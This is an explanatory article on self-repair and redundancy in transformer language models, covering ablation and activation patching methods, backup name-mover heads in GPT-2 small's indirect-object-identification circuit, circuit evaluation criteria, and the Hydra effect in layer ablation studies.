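# Self-repair, backup components and multiple valid circuits in transformers

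## Circuits, ablation and how a circuit is tested

Self-repair occurs in transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, when an experimenter disables one part of the network and later parts change their output in a way that partly compensates. It matters most to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of its internal parts. Researchers in this field often learn what a part does by removing it and measuring the damage. Self-repair reduces that damage, so a part that contributes a lot can appear to do nothing. Redundancy causes a related problem, because a network may contain more than one set of parts able to support the same behaviour. An explanation that names only one set can then be accurate but incomplete.

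### The residual stream

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work on circuits, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

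Heads and MLPs do not overwrite what came before them; they add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream: the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. If $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, then

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

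where $\Delta_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after the heads of that layer have added their outputs. (The formula leaves out biases and the normalization steps.) Applied layer after layer, it makes the final stream a plain sum, with one term for the embedding, one for every head and one for every MLP. The model rescales this final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

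A researcher can use the sum to examine how much each term added to a given word's logit. The sum also explains why a later component can react to a missing earlier one. A head in layer 10 computes its output from everything that layers 0 to 9 have added. If a researcher deletes the output of a head in layer 9, every later component receives a different vector and may compute something different. This can happen without a dedicated fault detector, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that the response will help. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by adding the negative of earlier outputs.

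A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or an edge (the connection through which one component's output enters another's input). A circuit is a subset of the components and connections that someone proposes to explain one behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) stress that "circuit" is an operational term. The circuit a study finds depends on how it draws the graph of components, selects edges and scores the result.

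### A running example: indirect object identification

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the paper calls the task indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. The proposed circuit contains 26 attention heads.

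Their main measure of success is the logit difference,

$$f = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

which is positive when the model prefers the right name. Over more than 100,000 sentences, generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because probability, unlike the logit difference, also depends on every other word in the vocabulary.

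Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give reasons for preferring the logit difference. The residual stream is a sum and the step from stream to logits is roughly linear, so a component that adds 1 to the logit difference does so regardless of what the other components add. Probabilities are not linear in the logits, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The subtraction also cancels the effect of components that favour names in general, which are not relevant to the IOI task. However, the measure can mislead when the model was confidently wrong, because an intervention that damages the model lowers the wrong name's logit and so improves the logit difference without restoring the correct behaviour.

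### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a component is to replace its output with something uninformative and let the model run on. There are three common replacements.

Zero ablation, the simplest choice, sets a component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences used the same templates as the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs for the task.

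Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on another input. A single replacement can be unrepresentative. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found substantial variance between them, although the average removed the layer's contribution as intended. The three kinds of ablation can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

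Resampling is one direction of a more general technique, activation patching. The researcher picks two prompts, a clean one on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted one on which it does not, runs the model on both, and then does a third run in which some activations come from the other prompt. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run and looks for what breaks. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run and looks for what restores the behaviour. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, state both as differences. Write $a$ for the clean prompt, $a'$ for the corrupted one, $S$ for the set of patched components, and $Y(a, S(a'))$ for the model's output on $a$ when $S$ takes the values it has on $a'$. Then

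$$\text{noising effect} = Y(a, S(a)) - Y(a, S(a'))$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(a', S(a)) - Y(a', S(a'))$$

The noising effect measures whether $S$ was necessary to maintain the behaviour, and the denoising effect whether $S$ is sufficient to bring it back.

Noising and denoising can identify different parts of the same circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising the head, the neuron or the word embeddings breaks the behaviour, so noising finds every part, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's clean output alone does not restore the behaviour, because the neuron also needs "Peace", which is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron's clean activation does,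 because that activation already reflects everything computed before it.

Patching in either direction detects only what differs between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the right answer changes from Mary to John and moves from the first name to the second. If the corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the answer still changes to John but stays in first place, so patching will not detect a component that carries only the position of the right name.

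### Direct effect and total effect

A component can influence the prediction by adding to the right logit itself, or by supplying something that later components use. The direct effect covers only the first of these. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compute it by projecting the component's output $c$ onto $w$, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the correct token:

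$$\text{DE} = w \cdot c$$

The formula holds the final rescaling of the stream fixed at its value in the intact run. If an ablation replaces $c$ with $\tilde{c}$, the direct effect changes by $\Delta\text{DE} = w \cdot (\tilde{c} - c)$. An unrelated replacement usually adds almost nothing to the correct logit, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is roughly $-\text{DE}$.

For the total effect the rest of the network is free to respond. McGrath and colleagues define both effects in the notation of causal inference, where $\text{do}(\cdot)$ means forcing a variable to a value. With $Y(x)$ for the logit on input $x$,

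$$\text{TE} = Y(x \mid \text{do}(c = \tilde{c})) - Y(x)$$

$$\Delta\text{DE} = Y(x \mid \text{do}(c = \tilde{c},\ \text{all other components} = \text{their intact values})) - Y(x)$$

Rushing and Nanda give a small example. A head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token. If nothing downstream responded, ablating the head would lower that logit by 0.5. The measured fall is 0.2. Later computation must therefore have supplied the missing 0.3, and this is the quantity they define as self-repair:

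$$\text{self-repair} = \text{TE} - \Delta\text{DE} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Without self-repair, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a component removes its own contribution and may also disrupt the input of later components that depend on it. In early layers, the effect through later components dominates, so a head there may add almost nothing to the logits directly and still be indispensable.

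Wang and colleagues measured direct effects by a slightly different method, which they call path patching. It replaces a head's output only along chosen paths. Here they chose the paths that reach the logits without passing through another attention head. Paths through MLPs still counted as direct, so their direct effect is a little wider than the projection above, and the numbers from the two methods are not strictly interchangeable.

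### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Ablation can also test a whole circuit. To run a circuit $C$ by itself, Wang and colleagues ablate every node of the model $M$ outside $C$. They write $F(C)$ for the circuit's average logit difference over IOI sentences and $F(M)$ for the intact model's. They use $F$ to define three criteria for a circuit.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform like the model, so that

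$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. Their IOI circuit has a gap of 0.46, which means that it recovers 87% of the model's 3.56. Many later papers report faithfulness as a fraction recovered, with 1 as the ideal, where Wang and colleagues report a gap, with 0 as the ideal.

A faithfulness test cannot show that a circuit is missing a duplicate sub-circuit. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical, separate sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that run in parallel and form an OR gate, so either one is enough to produce the answer. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but it describes only half of what the model uses.

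**Completeness** closes this gap by requiring the circuit and the model to agree under damage as well. For every subset $K$ of $C$, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the components in $K$ are ablated from both. In the example, take $C = C_1$ and let $K$ be all of $C_1$. The circuit is now empty and fails. The model still has $C_2$ and succeeds. The score is large, and $C_1$ is incomplete.

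The test covers every subset $K$ of the circuit, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads with the same role gave small scores. A greedy search, which built up $K$ one node at a time to maximize the disagreement between circuit and model, found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, close to the entire logit difference of the intact model. The published circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test, and most of the subsets responsible mix heads from several classes in ways that have no ready interpretation. Random subsets were still enough to show that a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, was incomplete. That circuit came within 0.1 of the model's performance and would have looked like the better explanation on faithfulness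 alone.

**Minimality** guards against padding. For every component $v$ in $C$ there should be some subset $K$ of the others for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large: once $K$ has gone, removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference. The subset $K$ is there because of redundancy. In the circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$, removing one component of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is intact, and a test without $K$ would throw out both halves as superfluous. Remove $C_2$ first, and each part of $C_1$ turns out to matter. In the IOI circuit every component passed, though for some the difference was as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

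### The complement test

Several later papers use "completeness" for a different check that takes less compute: removing the whole circuit from the model and seeing whether the rest can still do the task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) present both definitions in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* and report that the definition changed because a score based on too few subsets $K$ may be unreliable. "Complement test" is a less confusing name for the newer check.

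Its scoring varies from paper to paper. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as the share of performance that survives without the circuit,

$$\frac{F(M \setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. A perfect circuit gets 0. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the share that is lost, under the name "kill", and there a perfect circuit gets 1. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, keep only the edges that the circuit did not select and report the accuracy of the remainder. On IOI, where accuracy means ranking the right name above the other one, guessing would score 50%, so a remainder near that level has lost the ability.

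The complement test is the case $K = C$ of the criterion that Wang and colleagues proposed, so a circuit that satisfies the criterion for every subset must pass the test. A circuit can also pass the test without satisfying the full criterion. For example, if each of the two parallel sub-circuits has two heads in series, $a_1$ feeding $b_1$ and $a_2$ feeding $b_2$, the proposed circuit could be $\{a_1, b_1, a_2\}$. Removing it from the model leaves only $b_2$, which can do nothing alone, so the circuit passes the complement test. But when only $a_1$ is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails because it has only $b_1$ and $a_2$ left, while the model succeeds using its second pathway. A good complement score therefore shows that the circuit contains enough of every pathway to break it when removed, but not that it contains every pathway in full.

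A bad complement score is also ambiguous because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, components elsewhere may compensate once the circuit is removed. The same ambiguity affects the removal of a single head. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.1, the head may have contributed only 0.1, or it may have contributed 2 and other components supplied 1.9 of that after the ablation. A small total effect therefore doesn't show whether a component is unimportant or whether others compensated for its removal.

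## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, three attention heads produce most of the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. But the model does the task almost as well when they are removed, because other heads change their outputs to compensate.

### How the circuit picks the right name

At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query better get more attention weight, and the weights sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to average information from those positions, transforms the average and adds the result to the residual stream. An earlier head can therefore change where a later head attends by changing the later head's query.

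Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards. They used path patching to find the heads with a large direct effect on the logit difference, then the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input. The computation itself runs the other way. In the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it starts at the second "John". (Head 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.)

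**Detecting the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate token heads (0.1, 3.0 and, less cleanly, 0.10) attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Other heads get the same result in two steps. Previous token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about the first "John" to the word after it. Induction heads (5.5, 6.9 and, less cleanly, 5.8 and 5.9) then attend from the second "John" to that word. Induction heads are best known for continuing repeated sequences by raising the logit of B after "A B ... A". In the IOI circuit, their output instead indicates that "John" has occurred before and where.

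**Inhibiting attention to it.** Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for the subject, "John") act at the last word of the prompt. They attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51, and their output changes the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John". The output carries two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the outputs these heads produce on altered sentences, and the resulting logit difference was close to

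$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

with a mean error of 7% of the normal value. $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 when the position signal is the original one and −1 when it points to the other name's place. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. With both signals inverted the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

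With "John" suppressed, three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise the logit of the name they attend to. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For these heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

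Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are called negative name movers. They look much like name movers but write in the opposite direction, so they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge the prediction, which would avoid a large training loss when the model is wrong.

If the circuit relies on one name being repeated, repeating the other name as well should confuse the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John, whose name was already repeated, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time. The circuit describes only the attention heads and leaves the MLPs intact. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP after the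 first layer, the logit difference dropped to −1.1.

### Knocking out the name movers

Every class in the circuit had more than one head, which made Wang and colleagues wonder whether they had missed some. When they mean-ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than it should have if no other heads could copy the name.

Repeating the path patching with the three heads still ablated showed which heads now directly affected the answer. Heads that had contributed slightly in the intact model had become the main contributors. The negative name movers also suppressed "Mary" less strongly, and 10.7 now raised the logit difference, so part of the recovery came from weaker suppression rather than extra copying. A plausible reason is that negative name movers respond to a name that earlier heads have already written into the residual stream, and the ablation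 removes most of that signal.

After the knockout, the list of helpful heads also included S-inhibition heads, which already had a place in the circuit. From the rest, the researchers selected the eight heads whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2% and named them backup name mover heads. They describe the threshold as arbitrary but report that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

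The eight are a mixed group. Wang and colleagues sorted them by what they do in the intact model, before any knockout:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend and copy much as the name movers do.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both.
- 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and raises the logit of "John", the wrong answer.
- 9.7 attends to the second "John". The paper's main text has it copying that name, while the appendix has it writing negatively.

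A head that favours the wrong name could still qualify as a backup because the selection used effects measured after the knockout, while the sorting used behaviour before it. The head presumably acts differently in the two conditions. Only half of the backups are spare copies of a name mover in any straightforward sense.

### Effect on completeness and minimality

The smaller circuit, which had neither backups nor negative heads, was incomplete because it lacked the backups. Ablating the name movers from both that circuit and the full model leaves the circuit with no heads to copy the name, while the model still has its backups.

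Adding the backups and the negative heads closed that gap, but the greedy search still found similarly large disagreements for both circuits. Wang and colleagues list four of the subsets it found for the larger circuit. Each contains at least one induction head and one previous token head, but only one contains a backup name mover. The missing parts of the circuit probably aren't confined to the copying step, and some may be involved in detecting the repeated name.

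To establish that the circuit was minimal, Wang and colleagues had to show that each backup matters once some other heads are gone. Working inside the isolated circuit, they removed the three name movers, which lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.11, and then most of the backups one after another. (The 2.62 does not match the 3.10 implied by the circuit's 87% faithfulness, so these values are best compared with each other.) Removing the first two backups, 10.10 and 10.6, lowered the difference by 0.23 each. The largest change, 0.42, came from removing 11.2, which pushes the intact model towards the wrong name. The smallest changes, 0.04 each, came from removing 11.9 and 9.0, even though 9.0 resembles a name mover. The size of each change depends on the order of removal, and a different set of heads had been removed before 11.9 and 9.0 were tested. Still, the results give little reason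 to think that a head's resemblance to a name mover in the intact model predicts how much it will contribute as a backup.

In the same table, removing name movers 9.9 and then 10.0 lowered the circuit's logit difference, as expected, but removing a third name mover, 9.6, after them raised it by 0.20. The criterion depends only on the size of a change, so 9.6 passes it even though the circuit did better without it at that point.

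The knockout also caused a larger drop in the isolated circuit (19%, from 2.62 to 2.11) than in the full model (5%). The circuit contains all eight backup heads, so if the two figures are comparable, heads outside the circuit must have provided some of the compensation in the full model.

### The same knockout in 2026

Newer measurements agree with the earlier ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this circuit to test a method that looks for backups by comparing each head's ablation effect before and after the primary components are ablated. It also measures, by projection, the direct effect of each group of heads on the logit difference.

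| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Measured logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The small remainder comes from components other than attention heads. The ablation deleted a direct contribution of 2.52, but the logit difference fell by only 0.28. Under the earlier definition of self-repair, applied here to the logit difference, later computation compensated for about 2.24, or 89%, of the deleted contribution.

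When the three name movers were removed, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, rising by 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, by 1.17, so about half of the compensation among the heads came from heads not listed as backups. These 133 heads include the negative name movers, whose weaker opposition would count as a gain, but the group total does not separate them from the rest.

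The table also shows that the backups already contribute in the intact model. Wang and colleagues' own path patching found small positive effects before the knockout, although they introduce the backups as heads that copy the name only when the name movers are ablated. Gong and colleagues put the backups' combined contribution in the intact model at 0.57, or 22% of the logit difference. The backups also attend to the right name in the intact model, with an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. With the name movers present, head 10.6, a typical backup, gives "Mary" a weight of 0.29 and contributes 0.07. Its contribution rises to 0.21 when the name movers are ablated.

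The backups respond gradually, with no threshold at which they switch on. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers' outputs down in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output grew steadily, reaching 1.15 times its normal value at full ablation. Because the backups' contribution to the answer triples while their output grows by only 15%, the output must have changed mostly in content. To check that this change matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it did when the backups could respond.

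### Removing both groups together

To test whether the two groups compensate for each other, Gong and colleagues ablated each head individually, summed the damage, and compared that total with the damage from ablating the whole group at once.

| Ablated heads | Sum of single ablations | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

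Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. For random sets of eleven heads, the two amounts were about equal.

Ablating the backups in the intact model does about as much harm (0.30) as ablating the name movers (0.28), although the name movers' direct contribution is more than four times as large.

Even the joint figure of 1.30 understates the effect of these heads. With the name movers ablated, the backups contribute 1.68 directly, but ablating them as well lowers the logit difference only from 2.29 to about 1.27, so something else must have offset part of that loss too. With all eleven heads ablated, the model still keeps half of the original logit difference and answers correctly 71% of the time. The other heads and the MLPs evidently retain much information about the right name.

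### Why one knockout cost 5% and the other 11%

A fall from 2.57 to 2.29 is 11%, about twice the loss that Wang and colleagues reported. The two results are closer in logits, because 5% of 3.56 is about 0.18 and the loss in the later experiment was 0.28. The lower starting point explains part of the percentage gap, since a loss of 0.18 from 2.57 would be 7%. The remaining difference of 0.1 logits is similar to the variation between the four samples of prompts that Gong and colleagues used, where the standard deviation was 0.08 before the ablation and 0.11 after it.

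Differences in protocol could explain the remaining differences in the results. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, while Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which also removes the constant part of a head's output and may disturb later layers more. Wang and colleagues also drew their prompts from 15 templates with the names in either order, whereas Gong and colleagues used a single template with the indirect object first, and 96 prompts per sample. Because both studies used the same model, the difference in prompts probably also explains some of the difference in the intact model's score.

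No one has changed these settings one at a time while tracking the logit difference. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for backups with mean ablation and with two other templates, but they measured how well the search recovered the known backups, so their results don't show which setting is responsible. Under both protocols, the model keeps around nine tenths or more of its logit difference after losing the three heads that contribute most to it.

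### Name-copying heads beyond the circuit

The list of eight backups depends on a threshold and on one particular knockout, so it may not include every head that can copy names. Gong and colleagues looked for such heads without ablating the name movers. They selected heads that attend to the right name from the end of the prompt and whose weights tend to reproduce a name they attend to. The three with the largest direct contributions were the three known name movers. After setting aside borderline cases, they had five weak contributors left, including three from the original list of backups and two that were not on it, 11.1 and 11.6.

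The five heads were chosen using only the intact model, so the knockout could serve as an independent test. When the name movers were ablated, the direct contribution grew by 0.19 for these heads and by 0.05 for comparison heads in the same layers with similar effects in the intact model. This makes 11.1 and 11.6 good candidates for backups that the 2% threshold left out, although the results are for the five heads as a group, not for each one.

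Reading the weights alone produces a longer list. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced a method called MAPS that never runs the model on a prompt. It combines the matrix that determines what a head writes, $W_{VO}$, with the matrix $E$ that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix $U$ that turns the final vector into logits:

$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

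Each entry of $M$ measures how strongly the head promotes one token when it attends to another. To test a head for name copying, the method counts how many names in a list have themselves as the highest-scoring output. A head qualifies if at least 15% of the names do. The test for other relations, such as country to capital, works the same way but uses a list of pairs and doesn't require the correct output to rank first.

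MAPS recovered the known name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small, along with 25 other heads that perform similar operations and that earlier analyses had missed. These 25 include country-to-capital heads as well as name copiers, so the number is an upper limit on new name copiers. The 15% threshold is also much easier to reach than the 95% that the name movers scored on their own test, though that test accepted any of the top five tokens.

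There is some evidence that these labels reflect what the heads do when the model runs. When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads with the highest name-copying scores from the open model Pythia 12B, accuracy on a name-copying task fell from 100% to 24%. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 100%. But MAPS measures only what a head would write if it attended to a name. It leaves out the query and key weights, which determine whether the head attends to a name in an IOI sentence. Elhelo and Geva note that the extra heads may not take part in the IOI circuit and may belong to circuits for related tasks. A head that can copy names is therefore only a candidate backup, and a knockout is needed to test whether it acts as one.

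Larger models seem to have more of these heads. The MAPS analysis found 46 additional heads in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads in total, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) used path patching to find the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium. The circuit had all the classes of head from the smaller model, and many heads in the last third of the network contributed to copying.

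These heads also contribute to tasks that don't involve names. Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one. Most of the heads that copied the name, including 15.14 and 16.15, also copied the colour, and the two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues similarly found that most name movers and backups also promote the correct next token in repeated strings of random tokens. A head that is a backup in one task may therefore be used routinely in another.

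GPT-2 Medium has one active negative mover head, 19.1, which attends only to the second mention of the repeated name. Because it lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, it suppresses the wrong answer. In the path patching of Merullo and colleagues, it contributed more to the logit difference than any other head. Wang and colleagues proposed that the negative heads in GPT-2 small hedge the model's predictions, but that explanation does not fit 19.1. "Negative" refers to the direction in which a head writes, so a negative head can help or hurt the answer depending on which name it attends to.

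## The Hydra effect and how much self-repair occurs

The name-mover knockout showed self-repair in one small model on one narrow task. Two later studies looked for it more widely and tried to measure how much of a lost contribution comes back. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a larger model while it recalled facts. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models running on ordinary text.

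### Removing attention layers during factual recall

The 2023 Hydra study used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model was trained without dropout, the random disabling of units that Wang and colleagues had suggested as a cause of backup heads. The study used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt gave a subject and a relation, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the model had to supply the fact ("baseball").

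For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues measured the logit of the model's top-ranked token. They subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. For each layer, they then computed its direct effect on that logit and how much the logit fell when they ablated the layer by resampling. If nothing downstream compensated, the fall should have been at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers it was smaller, and outside the late layers the two were only weakly correlated.

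To find out why ablation did less damage than expected, they measured the direct effect of every layer before and after ablating one of them. Ablation cannot affect earlier layers, so any change in later layers is a response to it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the top token. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace the ones it lost. They acknowledge that the likeness is loose, because sometimes only one layer compensates and ablation still harms the model on average.

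The MLP layers responded differently. Many of them lower the top token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. This also counts as self-repair, although no component takes over the ablated layer's work.

### The compensating effect

McGrath and colleagues then added up these changes for every possible ablation. Write $A_l$ and $M_l$ for the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$, $L$ for the last layer, and $\text{DE}_{\text{abl}}$ for a direct effect measured while attention layer $k$ is ablated. The compensating effect is

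$$\text{CE}(k) = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L}\left[\text{DE}_{\text{abl}}(A_l)-\text{DE}(A_l)\right] + \sum_{l=k}^{L}\left[\text{DE}_{\text{abl}}(M_l)-\text{DE}(M_l)\right]$$

The MLP sum starts at layer $k$ because that layer's MLP comes after its attention. If the final normalization stays fixed, every change in the logit is a change in some component's direct effect, so this sum equals the total effect minus the change in the ablated layer's own direct effect.

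For each attention layer, the researchers fitted a straight line across the prompts, relating the layer's direct effect to the compensating effect after its removal. The slope estimates the share of the lost contribution that later layers restored. It was below 1 for every layer past layer 13, so compensation was incomplete. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, restoring about 70% of the loss.

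The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. That percentage measures how predictable the response was across prompts, not how much of the loss it restored, so a response that always restored a tenth of the loss could score just as high.

Compensation depended on the depth of the ablated layer. Early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, and very late layers have few layers after them that could respond. In between, later attention layers supplied most of the response to the earlier ablations, and MLPs supplied a growing share as the ablated layer got deeper. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of the response came from MLPs that suppressed the top token less, rather than from later attention layers taking over.

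### Are layers loosely coupled?

McGrath and colleagues also concluded that layers are loosely coupled, meaning that ablating one layer affects only a small number of later ones. In their examples, the later attention layers contributed almost exactly what they had before, apart from the one that compensated. But these contributions were measured as direct effects on one token's logit, so a later layer could have changed a lot in directions that don't affect that logit. McGrath and colleagues also note that the compensating layer may have replaced features that other layers needed, which would keep those layers' contributions steady even if they depended on the ablated layer.

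Measurements of whole layer outputs suggest tighter coupling, at least between neighbours. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's vector tended to point partly in the opposite direction to that of the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity was around −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

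Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer was reacting to the other by scaling a layer's contribution up or down in the input to the next. The opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote partly in the missing direction, most strongly early in the network. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the opposition, and the sample did not include Chinchilla. The two findings are compatible because a layer may react closely to its immediate neighbour while few layers change what they contribute to the top token.

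### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole attention layer removes a lot at once, and the Counterfact prompts are all of one kind. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time, on text from The Pile, the large, mixed dataset that Pythia was trained on. They tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters, most of them on a million tokens. They measured the logit of the token that actually came next in the text, whether or not the model had ranked it first.

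Self-repair is again $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$, the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose that the text continues with "baseball", that the intact model gives this token a logit of 14.0, and that one head contributes 1.2 of it directly. (The numbers are invented.) Replacing the head's output with its output on an unrelated passage leaves a contribution of 0.1. The change in direct effect is then 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1, and without any response the logit would fall to 12.9. The model might instead end up in one of these positions:

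| Logit after ablation | Δlogit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 + 1.1 = 0.5 | Later computation restores 45% of the loss |
| 14.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 + 1.1 = 1.3 | It restores more than the loss |
| 12.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 + 1.1 = −0.4 | It makes the loss worse |

The result of −0.4 is what Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, because later components do worse without the head. It is not self-repair in any useful sense. The signs reverse for a head that normally lowers the correct logit. Removing it should raise the logit, and self-repair then brings the logit back down.

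They also split the total by source:

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{h}\Delta\text{DE}_h + \sum_{m}\Delta\text{DE}_m + \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{norm}}$$

Here $h$ runs over the later heads and $m$ over the later MLP layers. The last term is the remainder, which they attribute to the final normalization. In the table's first row, the 0.5 might consist of 0.3 from heads, 0.1 from MLPs and a remainder of 0.1. The two sums correspond to McGrath and colleagues' compensating effect, but for removing a head instead of a layer.

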